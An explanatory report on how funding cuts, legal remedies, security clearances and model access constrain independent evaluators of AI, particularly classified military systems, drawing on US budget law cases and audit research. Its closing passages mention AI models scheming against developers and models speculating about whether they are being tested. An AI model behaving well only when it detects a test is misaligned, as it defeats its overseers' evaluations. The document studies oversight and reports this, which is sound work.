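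The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution lets a president withhold money that Congress has appropriated. The disputes in the Nixon cases were usually about whether a particular law required the spending or merely allowed it. That distinction is still a serious obstacle for an evaluator paid from a department's general research budget. In a 1993 case about the Indian Health Service's decision to drop a programme for disabled children, the Court held that judges generally cannot review how an agency divides up a lump sum. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes appropriations law as "often exempt from judicial review".

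### The foreign aid case

Foreign aid groups tested whether anyone besides GAO can make the executive spend appropriated money. Congress had appropriated more than $30 billion for foreign aid in 2024, and Trump froze it on his first day back in office. The groups sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by a federal agency ask a federal court to set aside the agency's unlawful actions.

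The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the plaintiffs on 13 August, holding at first that the impoundment act barred suits like theirs altogether. On 28 August it narrowed that holding, saying that private groups could not enforce the impoundment act itself but might still sue under the laws that had appropriated the money.

That same day Trump proposed to rescind $4 billion of the aid. The money would expire on 30 September, while the 45 days would run until at least 12 October. Critics call this a "pocket rescission", because the president can withhold the money until it expires, even if Congress rejects the proposal.

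A district judge ordered the government on 3 September to commit $10.5 billion in expiring aid, including the $4 billion. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order for the $4 billion, and the Court did so in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), four days before the money expired. The majority thought the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the impoundment act bars private suits of this kind. It also said the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. It called its view preliminary and gave little reasoning.

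Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, relied on the act's opening section, under which nothing in the act affects "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She added that the government had told the appeals court that private parties could still sue to enforce spending laws, then reversed itself within a month. Her reading of the text is stronger, and the majority did not answer it. But the order also depended on foreign affairs concerns, which would not help the government in a dispute over auditors or software testers.

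Lower courts have continued to hear such lawsuits despite the order. The foreign aid case was still going in February 2026, when the groups argued in their *Plaintiffs' opposition to defendants' motion to dismiss* (2026) that the order did not bar their claims. Lieberman (2026) reported in *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* that in September 2026 judges ruled against the administration in suits over withheld education research money and cancelled teacher-training grants.

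Trump announced a second pocket rescission on 25 September 2026, covering about $810 million. *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump’s funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026) reports that five days later Judge Jia Cobb temporarily stopped $56 million of it, for housing services, from expiring. A judge who acts before funds expire can keep them available while the case continues.

The timing of the second attempt also weakens the government's legal position. In 2025 the government told the Supreme Court that private suits would interfere with negotiations between the president and Congress. But the House had already left Washington when the 2026 proposal arrived, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, points out in *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. It adds that no court has upheld a pocket rescission on the merits. The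 Supreme Court could again avoid deciding whether pocket rescissions are legal by confirming that private groups cannot sue.

### Money marked for release next year

The inspectors general council is more exposed to repeated delay than to a pocket rescission, which would not destroy its fund because no-year money does not expire. OMB can leave money in the fund and mark it for the following year, as it did with $36.4 million in fiscal 2026.

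If OMB delays the council's money because it dislikes the council, the delay looks like an illegal deferral under the Impoundment Control Act. The act covers withholding by inaction, does not allow deferrals for policy reasons, and requires the president to report any deferral to Congress in a special message. The seven-week closure in 2025, which OMB staff had called a policy decision, fits best.

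The $36.4 million is a harder case. Budget law requires OMB to apportion no-year money for its most effective and economical use, which leaves room to save some for later. The council expected to collect about half of the sum during the year, mostly for the next year's work. GAO also distinguishes impoundments from the ordinary delays of running a programme. A challenger would have to show how much more the council could have spent in 2026, and that OMB withheld it for policy reasons. The council's requests to OMB would be the best evidence, but OMB has to publish only the apportionments it approves.

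### When a department ends a contract

A department that hires an evaluator by contract can usually end the contract without breaking any spending law, because federal contracts normally let the government terminate for convenience. Suppose an evaluator has a one-year, $2 million contract, and the department ends it after the evaluator has spent $800,000. The evaluator can generally recover the $800,000, a reasonable profit on the work done and the cost of winding down. It cannot recover the profit it expected on the remaining work or insist on finishing the tests. The department can often demand the unfinished work too, which may include early evidence of a problem.

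The tester would have to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion to overturn the termination itself. Courts presume that officials act in good faith and require strong evidence to the contrary. A dispute about the amount owed goes first to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide a large claim or set a date for deciding it. The tester can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where the United States is the only possible defendant, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) explains. By the time the board or court rules, the department may have been using the untested system for a year or more.

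A contractor whose contract is not renewed has almost no legal claim, because the government has not breached the contract. When the Pentagon cancelled the bidding for JASON's next contract in 2019, MITRE could at most have protested the cancellation. A bidder has ten days to bring such a protest to GAO, which then has 100 days to decide. But an agency needs only a reasonable basis for cancelling, and a change in its needs usually qualifies. A successful protest would have reopened the bidding but not obliged the Pentagon to award a contract. JASON's members could not have filed a protest because they were not the bidder. Section 222 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress before terminating its arrangement with JASON, but it probably gives the group no right to sue.

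In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a Kansas rubbish collector who had lost a county contract after criticizing the county's board. An evaluator whose contract ended because of a critical newspaper article could rely on that decision. An evaluator punished for its official findings might not be able to, because the court ruled in 2006 that public employees have no such protection for what they write as part of their jobs, and judges may treat contractors the same way. The evaluator would also have to prove the department's motive, which nobody has done for JASON.

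### Cancelled grants and the court that only awards money

Grantees once had better prospects than contractors because many could ask a federal district court to restore an award. Two Supreme Court orders in 2025 made this much harder. Both relied on the Tucker Act, which sends most contract claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims.

In April the Supreme Court let the Education Department stop paying terminated grants because it thought the grantees were probably trying to enforce a contract. Such claims generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot restore funding or block a termination, according to *Supreme Court Lifts Restraining Order on Grant Terminations*, an analysis by the law firm Blank Rome. A body that wins there may have dismissed its staff by the time it receives damages.

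The second order, in August, concerned medical research grants. Four justices would have sent the whole dispute to the claims court, and four would have left it in district court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote to split it between the two. As Blank Rome describes it, a district court may hear a challenge to the policy behind the cuts, but not to the terminations that follow from it. According to the legal blog MSLaw, suing in both courts at once is risky because the claims court may lose its power to hear a claim if a related one is pending elsewhere.

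The effect was visible in August 2026, when an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants but would not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). An evaluator could perhaps use Barrett's reasoning to challenge a department-wide ban on outside AI testing. To contest the termination of its own contract, it would still have to go to the claims court or a contract appeals board.

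Grantees do better when a statute required the spending. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had awarded $20 billion to non-profits to finance clean energy, and the money was already in accounts at Citibank when the EPA terminated the grants in March 2025. A district judge blocked the terminations within five weeks. A D.C. Circuit panel reversed that decision in September by two votes to one, but the full court restored the block in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026). Six of the ten judges found that the EPA had probably broken the law by trying to take back the money "based solely on a policy disagreement".

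The court published no full opinion. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* infers that the judges thought a district court could hear the case. Its author is a climate lawyer at a centre that supports the grantees' arguments. But Congress had repealed the grant programme in July 2025, and the judges split evenly on whether the repealed law still limits the EPA's power to end the grants in future. A court win against the executive may not help a body for long if Congress changes the law.

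The non-profits still can't spend the money, which they agreed to leave frozen during the appeal (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket*). In November 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case, in which $16 billion is now at stake (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*). The justices had not responded by 3 December (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*). These groups were paid in advance and still went more than 20 months without usable funds. However, Citibank held the accounts as the government's financial agent, and money in an ordinary bank account would be harder to freeze.

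### Who can sue for a body that cannot

The inspectors general council cannot easily sue OMB. Both are in the executive branch, and the Justice Department, which defends OMB, normally controls other agencies' lawsuits too. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over lost spending either. The challenge has to come from outsiders with standing, meaning that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that a court could probably remedy.

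An indirect recipient can meet that test, as Dallas County did in *Dallas County v. Kennedy* (2026), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In March 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cancelled more than $11 billion in pandemic-era health grants. Dallas County, which received its share through Texas, had about $2.9 million left to spend. The judge found that the cancellation had clearly caused the county's loss, and that Texas would probably pass the money on if a court restored it.

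The county also avoided the claims court, where it could not sue because it had no contract with the federal government. The judge concluded that the Tucker Act could not bar it from district court as well, though he acknowledged that higher courts might disagree. JASON's members are in a similar position, because MITRE holds the contract. They might be able to sue in district court, where MITRE could not, but they would still have to identify a law that the Pentagon had broken.

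Dallas County nevertheless failed to get an immediate order. It had waited about nine months to sue, while other local governments had sued quickly and won. It also failed to show which staff losses came from this grant, and the unspent money was less than 1% of its health department's budget. A small evaluator facing closure could show more serious harm, but it would need to sue within weeks and have accounts that prove the harm.

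The three watchdog groups suing over the council's money use its services but receive none of the funds. They may struggle to establish standing if they argue only that the closure harmed their missions, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization cannot gain standing by spending money to oppose a policy. Their loss of access to reports is a better argument, since the law requires the council to publish reports by inspectors general on Oversight.gov.

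OMB may also argue that it has already fixed the problem. The D.C. Circuit lifted a block on a broad OMB funding freeze because OMB had withdrawn the memo ordering the freeze, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. OMB has likewise released money to the council since the groups sued. But courts can still hear disputes that are likely to recur and end too quickly for a ruling. The groups have a reasonable case that theirs qualifies, because the council needs OMB's approval every October.

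### Making OMB publish what it releases

The lawsuits over OMB's apportionment database got further than most lawsuits over money. CREW and Protect Democracy, the non-profit behind OpenOMB, sued within three weeks of losing access to the database in March 2025. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. OMB*, decided on 21 July, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered OMB to obey the law requiring it to publish its apportionments and called its defence an "extravagant and unsupported theory of presidential power". The appeals court briefly suspended the order but refused on 9 August to block it while the government appealed.

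OMB's compliance remained in dispute. CREW asked the judge in September to enforce the order, and the appeal was still pending in December 2025, according to the case history of *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. OMB*.

The groups had two advantages over a body seeking its money back. First, Congress had ordered OMB to publish specific documents, and both groups could show that they used them. CREW searched them for withheld funds and alerted Congress and GAO, while OpenOMB had received 41,000 page views in under six months. Second, the groups were asking for information, so the government could not treat their case as a contract claim for money.

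Publishing apportionments can give people time to act, even though it releases no funds. A posted apportionment showed that OMB had given the inspectors general council no money beyond 30 January 2026, and the watchdog groups sued six weeks before that date. OMB later released more money, but the lawsuit may not have been the reason. Without the posted record, the groups would have needed a leak to learn of the deadline.

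An evaluator whose contract a department simply declines to replace has no such record to rely on.

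## How the threat of a cut changes what evaluators report

An evaluator that has little recourse if it loses its contract has good reason to avoid offending its funder. If the people it judges also decide whether to renew its contract, it may soften a finding even if no one has threatened it. Without falsifying anything, it could test the system in easier conditions, call a failure a limitation, or delay the report until after the decision to buy. The funder then gets a milder report without making a cut that a senator could question.

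### What a harsh finding costs

A simple formula gives a rough size for this pressure:

expected loss = rise in the chance of non-renewal × income at stake

Suppose an evaluator gets its entire income of $5 million from one sponsor. It thinks it has a 10% chance of losing the contract after a mild report and a 30% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report raises the chance by 20 percentage points, so its expected cost is 0.20 × $5 million, or $1 million. If that income came in equal parts from five sponsors who decided separately, a harsh report about one of them would put only $1 million at risk, and the expected cost would fall to $0.2 million.

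The smaller figure holds only if the sponsors decide separately. JASON had many customers, but they all ordered through one Pentagon contract, so for this purpose it had one sponsor. Federal sponsors also have OMB in common. Pasachoff explains in *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* that OMB's power to approve budget requests reaches nearly every agency, except a few that get most of their money from outside the government. If all five sponsors followed OMB's lead, the expected loss would again be $1 million.

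The formula also treats a 20% risk of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. A small non-profit would probably fear the risk much more than the certain loss, because losing the contract would force it to close. The formula also leaves out the reasons to report honestly, so it doesn't measure how often evaluators give in to the temptation to hide faults. A tester caught hiding a fault may lose its other clients, and many engineers would feel bound to report a dangerous fault whatever the consequences for them.

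Outsiders can't easily tell when evaluators have softened a report because of a threatened cut, since a softened report on a bad system looks like an honest report on a good one. Someone has to repeat the measurements to tell the two apart.

### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

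The plants chose the auditors and reported paying them about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

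- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

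Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would pass without looking implausibly low.

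| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors still skewed their readings. Several firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported far more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from firms changing their behaviour, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

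The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28%. This result is less secure than the one on honesty. The fall came almost entirely from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to 0.14 standard deviations or less. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

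### Was it the money or the checking?

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one alone. They also doubt that some would work alone. If a pool paid whichever auditor the plant picked, the plant could still shop for a lenient one. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and a bribe as well. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI, cites the trial as evidence that auditors report more accurately when a common pool pays them, but the pool was only one of the four changes.

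Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, suggest that checking the auditors' work and paying for accuracy made a difference. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump elsewhere. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules when the colleges had recently re-checked their work at one of those plants. The trial therefore gives little support to a reform that changes an evaluator's funder but leaves its work unchecked.

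Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, and the gap disappeared once issuers paid. Its ratings rose only for bonds with weaker credit or higher expected fees, and the formula predicts the link with fees. The higher ratings may have been more accurate, since a paying issuer might share more private information, but that would not obviously explain why they rose only for these bonds.

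Changing who pays an evaluator may only change the direction of its bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research in which people rating companies for investors leaned towards whatever suited their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An evaluator that depended on a congressional committee could likewise lean towards the committee chair's views.

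Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. The Gujarat auditors compared chemical readings with a fixed limit. Someone judging whether a targeting system is reliable has to choose the test scenarios and decide how many errors are too many, so a small bias is harder to catch. The Gujarat market was also so corrupt that it had much room to improve. A laboratory of career scientists would probably start out less corrupt and improve less.

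Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015, using software so that neither plants nor officials can choose them. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection. But according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, nobody has to publish the audit, and a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's, even when the auditor has nothing to fear from the plant.

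### How budgets steer government bodies

Auditors in Gujarat were private firms competing for clients. Political scientists have studied how money influences government offices, which can't look for other clients.

Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, asked whether budget changes influence federal regulators by limiting what they can afford or by signaling what politicians want. Carpenter found that the signal mattered and the overall limit on resources did not, and that agencies with more layers of hierarchy responded more slowly. If oversight bodies react the same way, a small cut could make one cautious while leaving it enough money to do its work. But Carpenter studied regulators, which are often supposed to follow elected politicians' wishes, and did not test whether reports became less honest.

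*Political Control and the Presidential Spending Power* (2019), which uses a 2014 survey about government service, found that presidents had more influence over spending in agencies that shared their views or carried out their priorities. Presidents may therefore not use money mainly against agencies that disagree with them. But influence over spending is different from influence over evaluators' findings, and the survey took place more than a decade before OMB withheld the inspectors general council's money.

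Uncertainty can also create pressure. In a discussion of public budgeting, Fisher and Nice point out that when budget decisions are repeatedly revised, staff may fear losing money they thought was settled. OMB's quarterly releases to the council could have that effect even if every payment arrived on time.

### Evidence from national audit offices

National audit offices, such as the GAO in the United States, audit the governments that fund them. INTOSAI Journal's *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence* uses the term "indirect interference" for pressure that restricts an office's budget, staff or access to documents without changing its legal powers. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices in which 44% reported interference in their budgets, including cuts and late payments. Finance ministries handled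 the budget requests of 74% of the offices, and only 20% sent theirs straight to the legislature.

The same survey found that the average office published 69% of its reports, down from 77% in 2020. The fall is consistent with either self-censorship or censorship by others, but the survey does not link it to budgets.

In interviews for the OECD/IDI study, several heads of audit offices described an unspoken expectation of loyalty to whoever had appointed them, and interviewees agreed that the hope of reappointment encourages an auditor to seek favour. These are perceptions, as the study acknowledges, and nobody checked them against the audits the offices produced. New Zealand removes the hope of reappointment by appointing its auditor-general for a single seven-year term.

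The trend is also unclear. The OECD/IDI study reports that audit offices' independence has declined for three surveys in a row. But *Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions (SAIs)*, a handout from INTOSAI, the offices' international association, says that the share of offices reporting executive interference in the budget process fell from 64% in 2017 to 40%. Both could be right, since the overall measure of independence also covers things like legal protection and access to information.

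It is harder still to show that independence improves government. Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, compared up to 40 countries and found that differences in audit offices' independence had no clear effect on fiscal policy, corruption or productivity. Forty countries are too few to settle the question, because many other things affect corruption and productivity. The study also measured national outcomes, not whether the audit reports were true. Still, it warns that an honest report may change nothing. In Gujarat, honest readings mattered because the regulator threatened to close the worst polluters or cut off their power, and often did.

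Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with AI evaluators. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that auditors may have conflicting financial incentives about publicly reporting a model's shortcomings, but it does not measure whether those incentives change what they report. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects fewer conflicts if a public body appoints the auditors of private companies' models. Public appointment helps less with military AI, where the public body may be the customer and want the system to pass.

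*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A reader could use such a disclosure to estimate how much income an evaluator could lose, but would still have to guess the chance of non-renewal.

### Telling retaliation from economy

When a funder does make a cut, outsiders usually have to infer the motive. Evidence about that motive is useful only if it would look different had the funder just wanted to save money.

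Timing is often weak evidence that a cut was retaliation, even though it is the most obvious clue. JASON produced about 15 studies a year, so almost any cut would have come within weeks of some report. A sudden departure from the normal schedule is stronger evidence, especially if officials spend months preparing a renewal and then drop it after a critical finding. The Pentagon dropped its planned renewal of JASON's contract in March 2019, days before the old one expired, but nobody has identified a report that provoked the decision.

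Any assessment of a cut should compare the saving with what would be lost without the work, and with any cheaper option the funder turned down. Congress rejected a plan that would have kept most of OTA's staff for two-thirds of the money. OMB saved nothing directly by leaving the inspectors general council's money in its fund. A trivial saving shows that the funder had some reason besides saving money, but it does not prove retaliation. Congress probably closed OTA to set an example for other cuts.

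A funder's stated reasons for a cut deserve more weight if they are specific, stay the same over time and rest on figures that predate the dispute. An agency that needs fewer studies should have a plan or budget showing when its needs changed. A funder that instead attacks the evaluator, as OMB did when it called inspectors general corrupt, is no longer arguing that the cut saves money. It may still sincerely believe that the work is bad, which is a different motive from saving money or silencing the evaluator, and sometimes a good reason for a cut.

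What replaces a defunded body can be the best clue to why it was cut, though the replacement may take years to appear. A funder that only wants to save money should be content with a cheaper body that is just as independent. A funder that takes over the work itself is more suspicious, as OMB would under the bill to abolish the inspectors general council. After OTA closed, Congress eventually gave technology assessment to GAO, which is also independent of the executive, and this counts slightly against the idea that Congress wanted to silence such work.

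Comparing a cut with what happened to similar bodies can also help explain it. A department that cuts every advisory group by a tenth is probably saving money, while one that cuts only the group that gave its favourite programme a failing assessment is probably retaliating. Real cases are seldom this clear. The Navy closed its research advisory committee shortly before the Pentagon dropped JASON, which could suggest either a general effort to save money or a general dislike of outside advice.

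A cut can influence other evaluators without the proof of motive that a court would require. If they suspect that a harsh report led to the cut, they will see a greater risk of losing their own funding over one, even if the suspicion is wrong. A funder that had an innocent reason can limit that damage by explaining the reason in detail.

### Why some dependence may be useful

A funder that can refuse to renew a contract can also get rid of an evaluator whose work is late, irrelevant or wrong. The inspectors general council's Integrity Committee badly overran its legal deadlines, and guaranteed funding would not have made it faster. An evaluator with secure funding might also study what interests its staff instead of what a decision-maker needs to know. Even the OECD/IDI study, which supports greater independence for audit offices, says that "independence does not mean lack of accountability".

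*Outsider Oversight* acknowledges that auditors build up expertise about a firm by working closely with it. But when Pymetrics, a hiring software company, was audited, it helped frame the auditors' questions, and the paper considers that this compromised the audit's independence.

Evaluators who depend on clients do not always benefit from leniency, either. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. A department that wants to convince Congress that its new system works may prefer a tester known for failing bad systems. This gives the tester some protection as long as the department expects its system to pass.

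These are good reasons to make an evaluator answer to somebody, but it need not answer to the programme it judges. Auditors in Gujarat earned their bonus for readings that matched those taken by engineering colleges, and the plants had no say in the bonus. This worked because a second team could return to the same chimney a few days later and measure again. To check a test of classified military AI in the same way, the second team would need its own security clearance and access to the same version of the model.

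## What a cleared AI evaluator depends on: pay, clearance and access to models

To repeat another team's tests of a classified military AI system, an evaluator would need money, a security clearance and access to the model. Different people can control each of these, and any of them could stop the tests. The best-known AI evaluators have mostly tested commercial models, whose secrets belong to companies rather than the state.

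### Government testers

The US government's main tester of advanced commercial AI is a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, its counterpart in Britain's science ministry.

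Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the American office for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That wording probably makes the figure a ceiling, so officials who disliked the office's findings could spend less on it without defying Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the office into law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal after conceding that nobody yet knew how much the office needed. Like the sums in Holt's bills to revive OTA, the $100 million would have been only an authorization, not an appropriation.

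CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, although it has kept its appropriation. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will mute findings to suit the industry, which it could do without cutting CAISSI's budget. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money. No altered report has come to light, and the office may have stopped publishing because staff were leaving and it had no permanent head.

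A small budget also makes outside partners attractive. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's work with the office. Scale also sells AI services to the Pentagon. Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

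Some government testers already work with classified material. In 2024 the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that rescued JASON, began tests in a classified setting to see whether Anthropic's Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. The agency can draw on cleared staff at Los Alamos and its other laboratories, which contractors run under long-term management contracts. But the agency is testing what a commercial model might tell a terrorist, not whether a military system works in battle.

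In the Pentagon, that second job falls to the armed services' own testers, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and DOT&E, which lost much of its staff in 2025. The AI office writes testing guidance and develops testing tools for the rest of the department. It also buys AI, and in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later the deputy secretary of defense put the office under the research and engineering directorate, which had dropped JASON. The Pentagon can easily clear all these testers, but they work for the department that buys the AI.

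### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a California non-profit, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It has not accepted money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Foundations, pooled funds, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute provide most of its income, and a contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part.

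METR has so many donors that it risks little of its income by criticizing one company. The donors could still bias its reports, because several of them fund work on catastrophic risks from AI and METR might worry about disappointing them with a reassuring report. METR also relies on AI companies for "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

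Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates. These rules stop a client from buying a particular finding, but the client can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

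In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y paid for a new product team, which is building software to monitor AI agents. Apollo is offering the software first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents, so it could end up reporting on a developer that is also its customer. One of Apollo's three board seats is reserved for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put Apollo's mission first. That director can object to a conflict of interest, but the other two can outvote them.

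Neither organization mentions a facility clearance when describing itself. Apollo is working towards commercial security certificates, which do not entitle anyone to see classified information.

### Who may handle secrets

Companies and non-profits that handle American classified information must follow eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of the federal regulations on national defence. An organization cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under a companion rule reproduced on CustomsMobile, it needs a government contracting office or an already cleared organization to sponsor it.

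The government must then find that access would meet a "legitimate" need of the United States or a foreign government, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The organization must also continue to need access to keep its clearance, according to another paragraph of that section, also on CustomsMobile.

Donations therefore cannot secure access. Even if METR raised enough money to test military AI for ten years, it would still have to wait for an agency to decide that it needed METR's help. The department that runs the system will often be the only agency with an obvious need.

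An evaluator could avoid asking the department to sponsor its clearance by working as a subcontractor to a cleared organization such as MITRE, which could sponsor it instead. But a cleared weapons maker can also sponsor subcontractors, so an evaluator might depend for its clearance on the company it was testing. Either way, the work would have to serve some government need.

Several agencies can grant facility clearances, including the Defense and Energy departments, and they normally accept one another's decisions. An evaluator that the Energy Department has cleared for nuclear work would not usually have to repeat the whole process for the Pentagon. A Pentagon programme could still decide that the evaluator has no need to see its secrets.

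The organization must also be American, with senior managers who are US citizens and hold personal clearances. The government checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, which might be a problem for Apollo. It also examines foreign income, so the British and European money that makes METR less dependent on American funders could complicate an application.

An evaluator that loses its clearance has little legal protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a "right" to a security clearance, and judges have rarely second-guessed the government's reasons for refusing one. The president can also act against a whole organization. On 9 April 2025 Trump issued a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The memorandum also suspended the clearances of staff at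 Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne, while agencies reviewed them.

SentinelOne did mostly unclassified work and continued operating, though Krebs resigned. An evaluator that tested only classified systems would have had to stop at once, even if it still had its contract and funds.

### When the last classified contract ends

If an evaluator's only classified contract expires and is not replaced, each thing the evaluator needs for classified work becomes harder to keep, though it does not lose them all on the same day.

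| What the evaluator has | After the need for access ends | What a restart takes |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | The government can end it administratively | A sponsor, a new government need and a fresh review of ownership and managers |
| Staff access | The employer must withdraw it, though earlier vetting may stay valid for a time | A fairly quick check after a short gap, or a new investigation after a long one |
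| Secure rooms | The government can withdraw its approval, though the evaluator keeps the building | A new inspection and approval |
| Classified test records | The evaluator can normally keep them for two years unless the agency objects, but must give them up if its clearance ends | The agency's agreement to hand them over again |

The records may be the hardest to replace. Without them, an evaluator cannot show that a new version of a targeting model performs worse than the old one, or defend an earlier finding if the department disputes it. The department may have the only remaining copies.

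The rules set no deadline for rebuilding. An evaluator whose clearance, rooms and vetting were all still valid might resume work within weeks of signing a new contract. If it had lost them, new top-secret investigations alone could take more than six months, and its best testers would probably have found other jobs. Rebuilding would take about a year, at a reasonable guess.

JASON restarted much faster in 2019. MITRE had plenty of other classified work, so losing the JASON contract did not threaten its clearance. A small evaluator with only one classified customer would not have that protection.

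### Access to the model

A developer can stop an evaluator's work by withdrawing access to the model, even if the evaluator keeps its funding and clearance. Access to commercial models is largely voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. OpenAI could end them without a vote in Congress or a cancelled contract that an outsider might notice.

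A developer can also reduce access gradually. In May 2026 Apollo Research described how testers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to check whether it has detected that it is being tested. The reasoning of leading models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, has included speculation about whether they are being tested. If the developer hid the reasoning, an evaluator could still run every test but would have trouble telling a safe model from one that behaved well because it had detected the test.

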